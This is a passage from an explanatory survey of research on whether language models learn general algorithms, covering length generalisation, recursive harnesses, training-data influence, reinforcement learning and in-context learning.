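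The error calculation can't explain why the models' reasoning got shorter. But the models used the algorithm on small problems, so the shorter reasoning doesn't show that they lacked it. They may have had too little room to finish. According to the theory that Petty and colleagues cite, the number of written steps must grow at least as fast as the number of rules times the string's length to the power 1.7. For 500 rules and 50 words, that product is nearly 390,000. This is only a rough guide because the theory leaves out constant factors, but it suggests that the hardest problems would need more text than a model can write in one answer. Writing a program or reporting that the problem was too long would have been a better response.

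### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies

The best-known argument about longer problems began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to reason less, although they had not reached their output limit. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

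Critics soon raised two objections to how the study scored answers. The first was that some correct answers were too long for the models to output. A tower of 15 discs needs 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. In his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that prints the moves, and reported that several wrote a correct one.

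The other objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, yet the study counted every answer to those versions as a failure.

The second objection is correct, and we can learn nothing about the models from those puzzles. The first applies to the tallest towers but not to the smaller ones. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which is well within what the models can write. But at that size, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish only 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right would almost never finish. Low scores on ten discs are therefore compatible with a model following a correct procedure and occasionally making a mistake.

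The models' success in writing programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi is also weaker evidence than it looks. The solution is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model can write it from memory. Doing so shows that the model can produce the algorithm as a working program, but not that it could have derived the algorithm or could carry out the steps itself. The replies also don't explain away the drop in reasoning, which Petty and colleagues found again in a different task with no unsolvable cases.

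Later models still have trouble with such tasks when they work in text alone. LongCoT, a benchmark that Motwani and colleagues released in 2026, links sub-problems that models can solve separately. Frontier models scored below 10% on the full benchmark when it came out, according to Zhang and Khattab's *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*. The best result Motwani and colleagues reported on LongCoT-mini, an easier set of 500 problems, was 38.7%, by GPT-5.2. The pattern resembles the one in the small path-finding networks, though models stronger than GPT-5.2 have since appeared.

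### Proposing a program instead of an answer

In the Tower of Hanoi, the model already had the rule. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) looks at cases where the learner has to find the rule from examples. One of its tasks is parity, which means determining whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. In the harder versions, only certain positions count, and the learner has to work out which ones.

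There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten hidden positions in a string of 100 digits. Each example rules out half of the wrong sets on average, so about 44 examples contain enough information to identify the right one. But a network trained by gradient descent learns almost nothing from them, because knowing only some of the positions, even nine of the ten, is no better than guessing for predicting the parity.

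The researchers compared several ways of learning from the same 200 examples. Some language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters trained on the examples directly. GPT-5-Thinking either saw the examples and answered new cases itself, or proposed up to five programs. In the second arrangement, it saw half of the examples, and the researchers ran each program on the other half and kept the one with the fewest errors. The table shows accuracy on new strings of 100 digits, where 50% is chance:

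| Method | All positions count | First half counts | 3 hidden positions | 10 hidden positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best small model trained on the examples | 52.2% | 51.3% | 54.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 answers directly, no tools | 82% | 66% | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-5 answers directly, with tools | 99% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-5 proposes programs, no tools | 100% | 51.1% | 50.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 proposes programs, with tools | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

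The trained predictors still failed when given more training data. A small network trained on 100,000 examples with ten hidden positions got all of those examples right but only 50.7% of new ones, so it had memorised the training set.

The fourth row of the table shows that asking for a program isn't enough. Without tools, GPT-5 found the rule only in the textbook version, where every position counts. When only some positions counted, it had to calculate which ones from the data, and for that it needed to run code while it searched. Tools alone weren't enough either. GPT-5 scored close to chance on most of the tasks when it worked inside two general systems for building machine-learning predictors, both of which let it run code.

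In these comparisons, the training and test strings had the same length. A separate experiment tested length generalisation with examples of length 10 and test strings of up to 100. The trained predictors' accuracy fell towards 50% as the strings grew. The proposed programs stayed highly accurate, and for parity with three hidden positions they stayed perfect. A Python program that adds up three digits works the same way however many other digits the string contains. Once the model has written such a program, the length generalisation comes from the computer running it, and the model's own per-step errors no longer matter.

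The method depends on the model being likely to propose the right program. Most of the targets were familiar, such as palindromes and prime numbers. GPT-5 scored 100% at recognising 100-digit primes, using a well-known primality test, but 80.6% when the question was whether the number plus 47 was prime. It did no better than chance on a task based on SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer or less familiar programs would probably need more attempts. The study shows that a frontier model can find and write down an exact algorithm from a few examples. It provides less evidence about whether the model invents the algorithm or recognises it, the question the unlearning experiments were meant to answer.

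### Recursive language models

A language model can decide whether an email is a complaint, which no short Python program can do. A recursive language model, or RLM, combines a language model with a program. Alex Zhang, a student of Omar Khattab at MIT, introduced the idea in a preprint at the end of 2025. Zhang's *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026) describes an RLM as a general harness in which a model can call itself from inside a programming session.

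Suppose a user wants to know how many of 3,000 emails are complaints. An ordinary model would receive all of them in its context. An RLM proceeds differently:

1. The harness stores the emails as a variable in a Python session. The main model, called the root, receives the question and perhaps a description of the variable, such as its size, but not the emails.
2. The root writes code to inspect the variable, for example by printing the first few lines, and decides how to divide it.
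3. Its code then passes each piece to a fresh call of the model, with a short question such as whether this email is a complaint.
4. The answers go into another variable. Code adds them up, and the root returns the total.

The root's context stays short because neither the emails nor the individual answers have to pass through it, and each smaller call is short too. With 30,000 emails, the loop has ten times as many iterations, but the root can write the same code and every call looks the same as before.

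According to a profile of Khattab by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, a conventional model trained to find two facts hidden in a long text fails when there are eight. Khattab says an RLM, by contrast, "extrapolates perfectly on the tasks that we've tried". Searching for hidden facts suits this harness particularly well, since a loop that finds two can usually find eight.

Even with the harness, if each call is 99% reliable, the chance that 3,000 calls are all correct is practically zero. But the reliability of each call no longer falls as the input grows, and a total can still be nearly right when a few calls are wrong.

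### Training on short tasks, testing on long ones

In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* (2026), Zhang and Khattab argue that a harness can supply the generalisation that the network lacks. Their main evidence comes from models trained inside an RLM on short tasks. According to Hurley's summary in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (2026), the trained systems still worked on inputs 8 to 32 times longer than the training tasks. They also carried a strategy from one subject to another when both tasks could be split into subtasks in the same way.

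The harness helps because it turns an unfamiliar task into a series of familiar ones. For example, counting complaints among emails and counting questions about places in a list of questions involve very different text, but a root model that never receives the text can solve both with almost the same series of actions. Zhang and Khattab describe each call as "locally in-distribution", meaning that it resembles something in the model's training data even when the whole task does not.

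Ben Burtenshaw has reproduced part of the result with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. According to Hurley, Burtenshaw trained it on 32,000-token inputs from TREC, a collection of questions to classify. The skill carried over to TREC inputs of 256,000 tokens, eight times as long, and to a spam task with 128,000-token inputs.

Training on short tasks can also teach the wrong strategy. *RLM Code*, by the developer shashikant86, describes a shortcut reported in Zhang and Khattab's article, where the root hands the whole problem to a single call. This works when the problem fits into one call, so training on short tasks can reward it, but it fails on long ones. The RLM Code software therefore includes an optional hint that tells the root to look for independent pieces and handle them separately.

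RLM Code also includes a demonstration that uses a fixed set of instructions in place of a trained root. It processes four commerce records and 32 customer support records with the same series of root actions. shashikant86 notes that this tests the harness and doesn't reproduce the training results. But it does show that a system can handle an input eight times as long without any model having learned a strategy for doing so, because a person wrote the loop.

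### Tips for GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini

A model that hasn't been trained to use the right tools may use them badly even when it has access to them. Zhang and Khattab put GPT-5.2 inside an RLM, which raised its total score on LongCoT-mini from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, partly because code can solve many of the chess problems outright. But its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When Raymond Weitekamp earlier ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an RLM, it also scored very low in those two subjects.

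LongCoT suggested that RLMs might be poorly suited to problems whose parts depend on one another in complicated ways. Zhang read the records of the failed attempts and found more mundane causes. The model often tried to solve a mathematical step by brute force until the session crashed. When it divided a problem sensibly, it rarely checked whether the partial answers were right.

He then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read the records and write advice for the root. The advice described how LongCoT problems are built, worked through an invented example and warned against brute force. With the same advice for every problem, the total rose to 65.6%. Similar advice for GPT-5.2 without the RLM generally made its results worse, even after more attempts to improve the wording.

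The last comparison is the most informative because it suggests that knowing how to divide a problem doesn't help much if the model has to keep track of all the parts in its own reasoning. The rise to 65.6% may overstate the benefit, because Claude Code wrote the advice after seeing attempts at the same 500 problems. A fair estimate would need new problems.

### A test for harmful transfer

If a harness makes different tasks look alike, a model might apply a strategy to the wrong one. Hurley tested this with two tasks based on the same emails. The first was to count the emails with a certain property, which a model can do by counting in each section and adding the totals. The second was to count the different people who had sent emails. Adding the totals doesn't work for the second task, because someone who appears in two sections gets counted twice.

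Hurley compared Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with and without an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for use in an RLM. If the adapter had taught the model to add totals everywhere, the adapted model should have done worse than the original at counting senders and about the same at counting emails.

The first version of the test was too hard, and the adapter scored zero on both tasks. After a redesign, five new pairs of problems were too easy, and the model counted the senders correctly every time, with and without the adapter. Hurley then ran 13 pairs with two random seeds, which change only the randomness in the model's answers. With one seed, accuracy at counting senders minus accuracy at counting emails was 8 points lower for the adapter than for the base model. With the other seed it was 46 points lower, mostly because the adapter was better at counting emails. The double-counting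 error was equally common with and without the adapter, at 2 of 13 with one seed and 1 of 13 with the other.

Hurley concludes that the test neither shows harmful transfer nor rules it out. The test also didn't measure whether the root took similar actions in the two tasks, as the prediction requires. The positive results on length therefore stand, but it is still unclear whether the trained models choose a decomposition to fit the task or use the same one for every task.

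### Whose algorithm is it?

When an RLM counts 30,000 emails correctly, the system as a whole has followed a procedure that works at any length. Several parties may have contributed to that procedure, and how much each contributed differs between the cases above.

In the RLM Code demonstration, a person wrote the decomposition, so Chollet's remark about the engineer who codes the solution fully applies. On LongCoT-mini, GPT-5.2 wrote the code for each problem, while another model gave general advice on how to divide them. In Zhang and Khattab's training runs, the harness gave the root a variable, a programming session and a way to call itself, and the root had to decide how to use them. Training put that decision into the weights. The harness still narrowed the choice, since a root that can't read the input has little option but to write code that divides it.

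Zhang would question whether the division between network and harness matters. He argues that a language model is any function from text to text, and that a network inside a harness qualifies as much as a network alone. That view is reasonable for someone who wants 30,000 emails counted. But the division still matters when asking what the network learned in training, because removing the harness also removes any algorithm that belongs to it, unless further training has moved that algorithm into the weights.

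A practical way to separate the model's contribution from the harness's is to change one and keep the other fixed. If a different model in the same harness handles long inputs equally well, the harness is probably responsible for most of the success. If the same model divides a new kind of task correctly without a hint, and changes its method when adding up the parts would give the wrong answer, the model is choosing the algorithm. Hurley's pair of tasks tested the second case, and the test is worth repeating with tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy.

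## What training data and reinforcement learning add

If a model still has an algorithm without its harness, the algorithm is in its weights, and training must have put it there. Training text can describe a procedure for any input, as a textbook page or source code does, or apply it to one input, as a worked example of 358 + 247 does.

Gradient descent improves the model's predictions of both descriptions of procedures and worked examples. To predict a description, a model only needs to recite it, and it could recite the rules of column addition without being able to add. Reciting isn't enough to predict worked examples, because the numbers keep changing. A circuit that used the description to produce the next line of an example would improve predictions for all the examples. A model with such a circuit might also be able to carry out a procedure that was described without examples.

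This is only a hypothesis about how procedures get into the weights. One team has tested it by tracing answers back to training documents, and another by adding new descriptions to the training data.

### The documents behind an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to estimate how much a training document raised or lowered the probability of a given answer. Measuring this exactly would require retraining the model without the document, which would take far too much computation to repeat for millions of documents. An influence function approximates the result from the directions in which the document and the answer would change the model's weights. To check the method, the team removed the most influential documents from a small model's fine-tuning data and retrained it. Its accuracy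 fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" examines two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, for which it wrote out its steps. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. For each answer, the researchers ranked 5 million documents by their estimated influence on it. The documents were sampled from the data used in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

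For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%.

This comparison makes the difference look clearer than it is, because there were few mathematical answers to find. When the team searched part of the sample for the slope and equation problems, they found answers to only three individual steps. Two-step arithmetic is a fairer test, because the sample contained answers to some of the steps for 13 of the 20 questions. The documents containing those answers did not rank in the top 500.

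The pattern across questions is more informative. A document that influenced one slope problem tended to have a similar influence on the others, even though the numbers differed. If the model were blending the answers to problems with similar numbers, it should have relied on different documents each time. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did most control questions, which looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. The researchers think the shared procedure explains most of the correlation and the shared layout of the written steps explains some of it.

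Many of the influential documents described the procedure itself. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. One of these documents was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x.

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that documents outside their sample might contain the answers and have more influence. They consider this unlikely for sums as simple as 7 − 4. Their method also leaves out attention layers and later fine-tuning, and it identifies influential documents without showing what the model computes. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found could also come from a broad set of documents that influence many sums alike.

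### Running a program known only from its code

In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Cook, Sapora and colleagues trained language models on a program's source code, without any examples of its inputs and outputs, and then asked the models to run the program.

Suppose a program doubles any number above 10 and adds 7 to any other number. The training data includes this code under an invented name. The test gives the model only the name and the input 14, and the right answer is 28. An instance mapping can't supply that answer, because the training data never linked 14 to 28 for this program. Lookup-style generalisation can't either, because it blends answers from the training data, which includes none from this program.

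The main experiment used randomly generated Python programs that combine arithmetic with loops and conditions. The models were Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training had two stages:

1. The model saw the code of one group of programs, together with examples of those programs being run.
2. It saw the code of a second group, without examples.

The Qwen3 models got nothing right on the second group before training, and either stage alone produced little or no improvement. After both stages, Qwen3-14B got an average of 37% right. The first stage apparently teaches the model to connect code with what the code does, and the model can then apply that connection to new code.

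The method worked only when the code appeared after many differently worded requests. Models learned better from code than from an equivalent description in English, although the difference was smaller in larger models. They were also less reliable when using code learned in training than when the code was included in the prompt.

With chain of thought, a model could recall the code from its weights, write it into the context and work through it there. In that case, its weights would have stored the program's text rather than a circuit that runs it. But the models also got some answers right without writing any steps, so at least some of the computation happened inside the network. GPT-4o could also apply two separately learned programs in succession without writing any steps, which the smaller models could not.

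Cook and colleagues also reversed the order, showing the models all the code first and then having them practise running some of the programs. Reinforcement learning worked better for this practice than supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers. Models given supervised training first memorised the examples and only later generalised to the other programs, a delay that resembles grokking. On exercises from the programming site Leetcode, which the models had probably seen before, models that learned the code first did little better than models that only practised.

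A further experiment used invented ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When GPT-4o learned a cipher from examples dominated by a few common shifts, it did worse on the others. Its accuracy depended less on the shift when it learned from the cipher's code, and a mixture of code and skewed examples gave the best results. Learning from a description such as code can therefore prevent a model from picking up a heuristic that fits only the common cases.

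For the programs it tests, the design rules out instance mappings more directly than any comparison of old and new benchmark problems does. It gives much weaker evidence that the models learned an algorithm in the strict sense, because the 14-billion-parameter model still failed most of its attempts.

### What 128 attempts can hide

Reinforcement learning can train a model without a description or a worked answer. In GRPO, the version used by most of the studies below, the model attempts a problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If every attempt fails, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

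Since the method can reward only what the model already produces at least occasionally, researchers disagree about whether it creates new procedures or makes existing solutions more likely. They often try to settle the matter with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
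|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 2% | 28% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 64% |

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 2% to 40%. Someone who asks once gets the right answer twenty times as often. But with 128 attempts, the original model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once, so most of the difference disappears.

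In an influential 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models by whether they could solve a problem within k attempts. According to the summary in *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), the advantage of models trained with reinforcement learning shrank as k grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently, without giving it new abilities.

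A high pass@128 doesn't show that the original model had a procedure, which weakens the argument. If the answer is always a whole number from 0 to 22, random guessing is right once in 23 attempts on average, so its pass@128 is 99.7%. On a benchmark that checks only final answers, the guesser would appear able to solve nearly every problem.

A 2% success rate can also come from a sound procedure carried out badly, because errors compound across steps. If the procedure has ten steps, raising the reliability of each from 68% to 99% raises the overall success rate from 2% to 90%. The model can then usually do something it previously managed only by luck, though whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

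A pass@k of zero does not prove that a solution was absent. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so "absent" can only mean too rare to find in a realistic number of attempts. To learn more, researchers need to check the steps as well as the answers, and to know what was in the pretraining data.

### Turning single steps into shortcuts

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) met both requirements with an artificial language of 20 letters. Its rules let a letter stand for a longer string. If b stands for "dff", c for "ae" and a for "bc", the word "dffae" shrinks to a single letter in three steps: dffae → bae → bc → a.

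Researchers pretrained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of single steps, some expanding a word and some shrinking it. The reinforcement learning task was to shrink a long word to a given letter. The model earned a reward for writing its steps in the right format and ending on the right letter, whether or not each step followed the rules. It also had to finish within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

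Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 62.5% of the easiest problems within 1,024 attempts. It solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, which had 16 problems each, in more than 32,000 total attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems in these groups within 16 attempts.

The model developed shortcuts. One kind combined successive steps, going straight from "bae" to "a". Another carried out two separate steps together, turning "dffae" into "bc". The model first became better at single steps. Combinations of successive steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. The model also kept reusing the combinations it had found. This is a form of amortisation, since the model learned to do in one step what it had previously done in several.

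The team compared GRPO with a simpler method that discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. The simpler method improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. The results differ because the methods treat bad steps differently. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. Imitation trains the model to repeat the shortcut along with the rest of the successful attempt, whereas GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it appears in half of the successes but all of the failures.

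Models also developed shortcuts earlier, and used more of them, when they had seen many shrinking steps in a row during pretraining. A model that had seen about as many shrinking steps, but fewer in a row, did much worse. Besides knowing the individual rules, the model needed some experience of using them one after another.

The token limit makes it less clear that the model went beyond its original abilities, because with more tokens the original model might have solved the hard problems through single steps. The study shows that reinforcement learning can build a new, shorter procedure, but not that it can teach a model to solve problems for which the model had no usable method.

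Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model about 100 times larger. The model had to simplify logical circuits within 128 tokens. They gave the logical operations meaningless names and taught the model to remove one operation at a time. Even with 1,024 attempts, it rarely solved circuits that needed a shortcut. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 such circuits within 16 attempts, and a program confirmed that every step in those solutions was valid.

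The model's shortcuts worked with variable names it had not seen, so it had not memorised particular strings. It also applied one shortcut that training had never required, on 7 of the 9 circuits where it was useful. Like the shortcuts the model had learned, this one removes a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The model never used a different kind of shortcut, which simplifies "(X and Y) or X" to X, although it would have helped on 11 circuits.

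### The edge of a model's competence

Researchers can more easily measure how much help a model needs from pretraining when they can vary that help. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained models with 100 million parameters on computer-generated word problems. (Xiang Yue is not the Yang Yue who made the pass@k argument.) The researchers counted an attempt as right only if its steps were right too, which removes most lucky guesses.

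Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On new problems in this range, reinforcement learning improved the chance of a right first answer but not pass@128, as Yang Yue and colleagues would predict. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both at those lengths and on problems with 15 to 20. Using much easier or much harder problems didn't reliably have this effect.

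This fits the way GRPO learns, which is by comparing a model's attempts at the same problem. If the model has a 0.1% chance of success, eight attempts will include a correct one less than 1% of the time, so there is rarely anything to reinforce. If it almost always succeeds, there are few failures to compare with the successes.

A second experiment changed the setting of the problems instead of their length. The pretraining data included problems of all lengths in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. With 1%, they learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

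The result partly supports both sides of the dispute. The models learned to build long solutions that had not appeared in that setting during pretraining, but only if pretraining had supplied the basic pieces. Although one per cent is a small share, it could be as much as 100 million tokens in a pretraining set of 10 billion.

### Chains of school problems

Motwani and colleagues worked with an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct. Nobody outside its developer knows exactly what its training text contained, so their study controls only the later training. The researchers linked problems from GSM8k, the school word problems described earlier, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. If a babysitter earns $10, for example, the next problem might involve a wallet that costs ten times as much.

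The model earned a reward only for the final answer. Training began with single problems and moved on to chains of two, three, four and five. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt:

| Problems in the chain | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Gradually longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 83.2% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 18.4% | 36.4% |
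| 5 | 3.6% | 2.1% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

The original model solved 35% of two-problem chains, but it should have solved 69% if errors on each problem were independent. Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence that long chains need a separate skill, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Memorisation could also contribute to the gap, because chaining can change the numbers in a familiar problem so a remembered answer no longer works. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

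The order of training mattered. Training only on chains of five left the model at 1.5% on those chains, because it rarely received a reward. Training on an equal mixture of all lengths did even worse.

On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the gradually trained model kept a clear advantage even with 128 attempts, while the model trained only on single problems did not. The researchers conclude that the model learned new abilities from reinforcement learning. However, they graded the solutions by their final answers, so the pass@128 results don't show how many solutions had sound steps throughout.

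Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Accuracy on logic problems rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it to 12.4%. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%. Accuracy on geometry problems fell from 3.7% to 2.6%.

### Taking combined steps apart

Reinforcement learning can also split a procedure into smaller pieces. Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Zipping the Thought*, using long calculations modulo 23. Starting from 5, a model might have to add 4, multiply by 3 and subtract 2. A full solution writes the result of each operation, which gives 9, 4 and 2. A compressed solution handles two operations at a time, so it goes directly from 5 to 4 and then has one operation left.

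Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B first received supervised training on compressed solutions with 8, 16 or 24 operations, so no operation was ever left without a pair. The models could then solve longer problems with an even number of operations, but scored close to chance when the number was odd. After reinforcement learning on problems with 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations, they began to solve odd-length problems with between 25 and 103 operations, although they had never been shown how to handle the unpaired last operation.

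During this training, the solutions first became longer and then shorter. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the models went back to single operations before settling on pairs with one operation at the end.

The study also linked compression to memorisation. The researchers compared training on 6,000 examples once with training on them 64 times. Repetition helped models whose solutions named both operations in each step, but harmed models whose solutions left out the first operation and its result, probably because those models began to fit the particular examples.

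Matsutani and colleagues go too far in presenting the odd-length result as support for the view that reinforcement learning discovers solutions the base model lacks. Both models had almost certainly learned to add and multiply single pairs of numbers in pretraining. Reinforcement learning probably recovered this skill after supervised training had hidden it by teaching the models to work in pairs, though their use of it at the end of a long compressed solution was new.

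### Assembly from existing parts

The findings of the four reinforcement learning studies fall between the two sides of the dispute. Through reinforcement learning, models learned to combine parts into procedures that they had almost never produced in full before. But in each case the models already had the parts, or probably had them, and training could improve the models only if they already succeeded occasionally. When pretraining had covered a task well, reinforcement learning mainly made correct answers more frequent.

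This also explains how both sides could report sound results. Zhang and colleagues point out that the researchers who found no new abilities mostly tested standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while those who found new abilities mostly used artificial tasks that pretraining barely covers.

It is hard to say which situation a frontier model is closer to. Only two of the studies used models whose pretraining data were fully known, and the larger had 100 million parameters. The models in the other studies had 3 or 4 billion. Nearly all the training tasks had simple rules and answers that a program could check. A frontier model is trained on far more text, so it starts with more parts to combine, but that text is also more likely to include the finished procedure. Its developers may also reward runs guided by a harness, and the harness can supply part of the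 method.

Experiments on small models show that reinforcement learning can build a procedure from simpler ones, but not how much of a frontier model's ability came about this way. Outsiders usually can't sample such a model from before reinforcement learning, or search its pretraining text for a procedure that seems new.

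## How models adapt during a task

A model with fixed weights can still learn a new task from its context, which is called in-context learning. Suppose a prompt contains "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 8 → 17, 10 →". A model that continues with 21 has doubled the number and added 1, a rule that the prompt never states. If the examples were "3 → 9, 5 → 15, 8 → 24", the same weights should produce 30.

Models can adapt during a task because the computation for each new token draws on the activations for earlier tokens, including those in examples, notes or written reasoning. When a model answers correctly after seeing examples, it may have inferred the rule from them or recognised a pattern that is common in its training text.

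### A learning algorithm inside a prompt

A network with fixed weights can, in principle, run a learning algorithm. *Inference-Time Learning Algorithms of Language Models* (Akyurek, 2025) proved that a large enough transformer can do linear regression on examples in its context, either through repeated small corrections or with a formula that gives the solution directly.

Take the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), and suppose the task is to find w in y = wx. The method of small corrections could start from w = 0 and repeatedly add a tenth of Σx(y − wx):

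0 → 1.5 → 2.25 → 2.625 → … → 3

The formula gives the same answer at once:

w = Σxy / Σx² = 15 / 5 = 3

Making these small corrections to w is gradient descent, but w is a temporary value among the activations, and the network's own weights don't change. Akyurek also found quantities from these calculations inside transformers, which is better evidence than accuracy alone that the transformers perform them. In a separate experiment with artificial languages, language models developed circuits that approximately track which symbols tend to follow a given short sequence.

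These are simple problems with known solutions. Akyurek also reports that language models did much worse on counterfactual versions of tasks they normally do well, which change one of the usual assumptions. Some of their ordinary success must therefore depend on familiarity with the usual versions.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests models on less familiar material, streams of symbols from processes that move between hidden states at random. To predict the next symbol well, a model has to infer how the process behaves and which state it is probably in. The models' errors fell rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. Most of the six models ended up more accurate than the simplest statistical predictors, although Gemma-4-E2B often did not. This comparison measures the models' accuracy and does not identify the algorithm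 they use.

### Meanings that models encode but don't use

A model may form a useful representation from its context and still be unable to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving ordinary words new meanings. They assigned 16 or 25 unrelated words to positions on a grid or a line, without showing the model the layout. For a grid, the model was given the words in the order a random walk visited them. For a line, it was given randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words.

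Three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B read sequences of words that traced a walk between neighbours on a hidden grid. With enough text, words that were close together on the grid came to have similar activations, so the models had encoded the layout. The models reliably continued the walk with a neighbouring word when it formed the beginning of their own reply, but often failed when it was in the user's message. The only difference was a few tokens between the walk and the prediction, and the activations encoded the layout about equally well in both cases.

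A harder test added a rule, such as "two steps down", which turns "city" into "wing" if "wing" is two rows below "city". The model usually saw ten such pairs and then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the smaller grid, accuracy reached only about 40% for rules of one or two steps. Picking a neighbour at random would score about 30% on the one-step rule.

The models did much better when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, and some scored above 75%. They could therefore often find the rule from the examples, but mainly struggled to use a layout they had worked out for themselves.

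Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason in writing before answering. Some had partial success with lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. When asked what structure lay behind a walk, they usually but not always identified a grid.

The result for the open models is stronger because the researchers could see that the activations contained the layout. They couldn't inspect the activations of the frontier models, which may never have worked out the layout. The models also date from 2025 and worked without tools. A short program could record which words appear next to each other and reconstruct the grid.

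### Comparison with an exact standard

A few examples often fit several rules, so a good learner should be unsure, to the right degree, about which one is correct. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) introduces a test called F-ICL that calculates how unsure a learner should be.

The test uses a simple imaginary computer with five instructions, which move along a strip of bits, flip a bit, or start or end a loop. Ozelim and Zenil listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs more weight. Each example rules out the programs that contradict it, and the weights of the rest give an exact probability for every possible answer. If two programs with different answers remain and the shorter has eight times the weight, its answer gets a probability of 8/9.

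Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 model set-ups, including different versions of the same model. The best got 92% of answers right after eight examples, but the average was 62%. The exact method reached 98% after four examples and 100% after five.

The models' probabilities matched the standard poorly. Of the 81 set-ups that reported probabilities, 78 were further from the standard than a predictor that gives equal chances to 0, 1 and the end of the output at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol got 86% of answers right, but its probabilities scored 0.33 on a scale where the equal-chances predictor scores 0.5 and the exact method scores 1.

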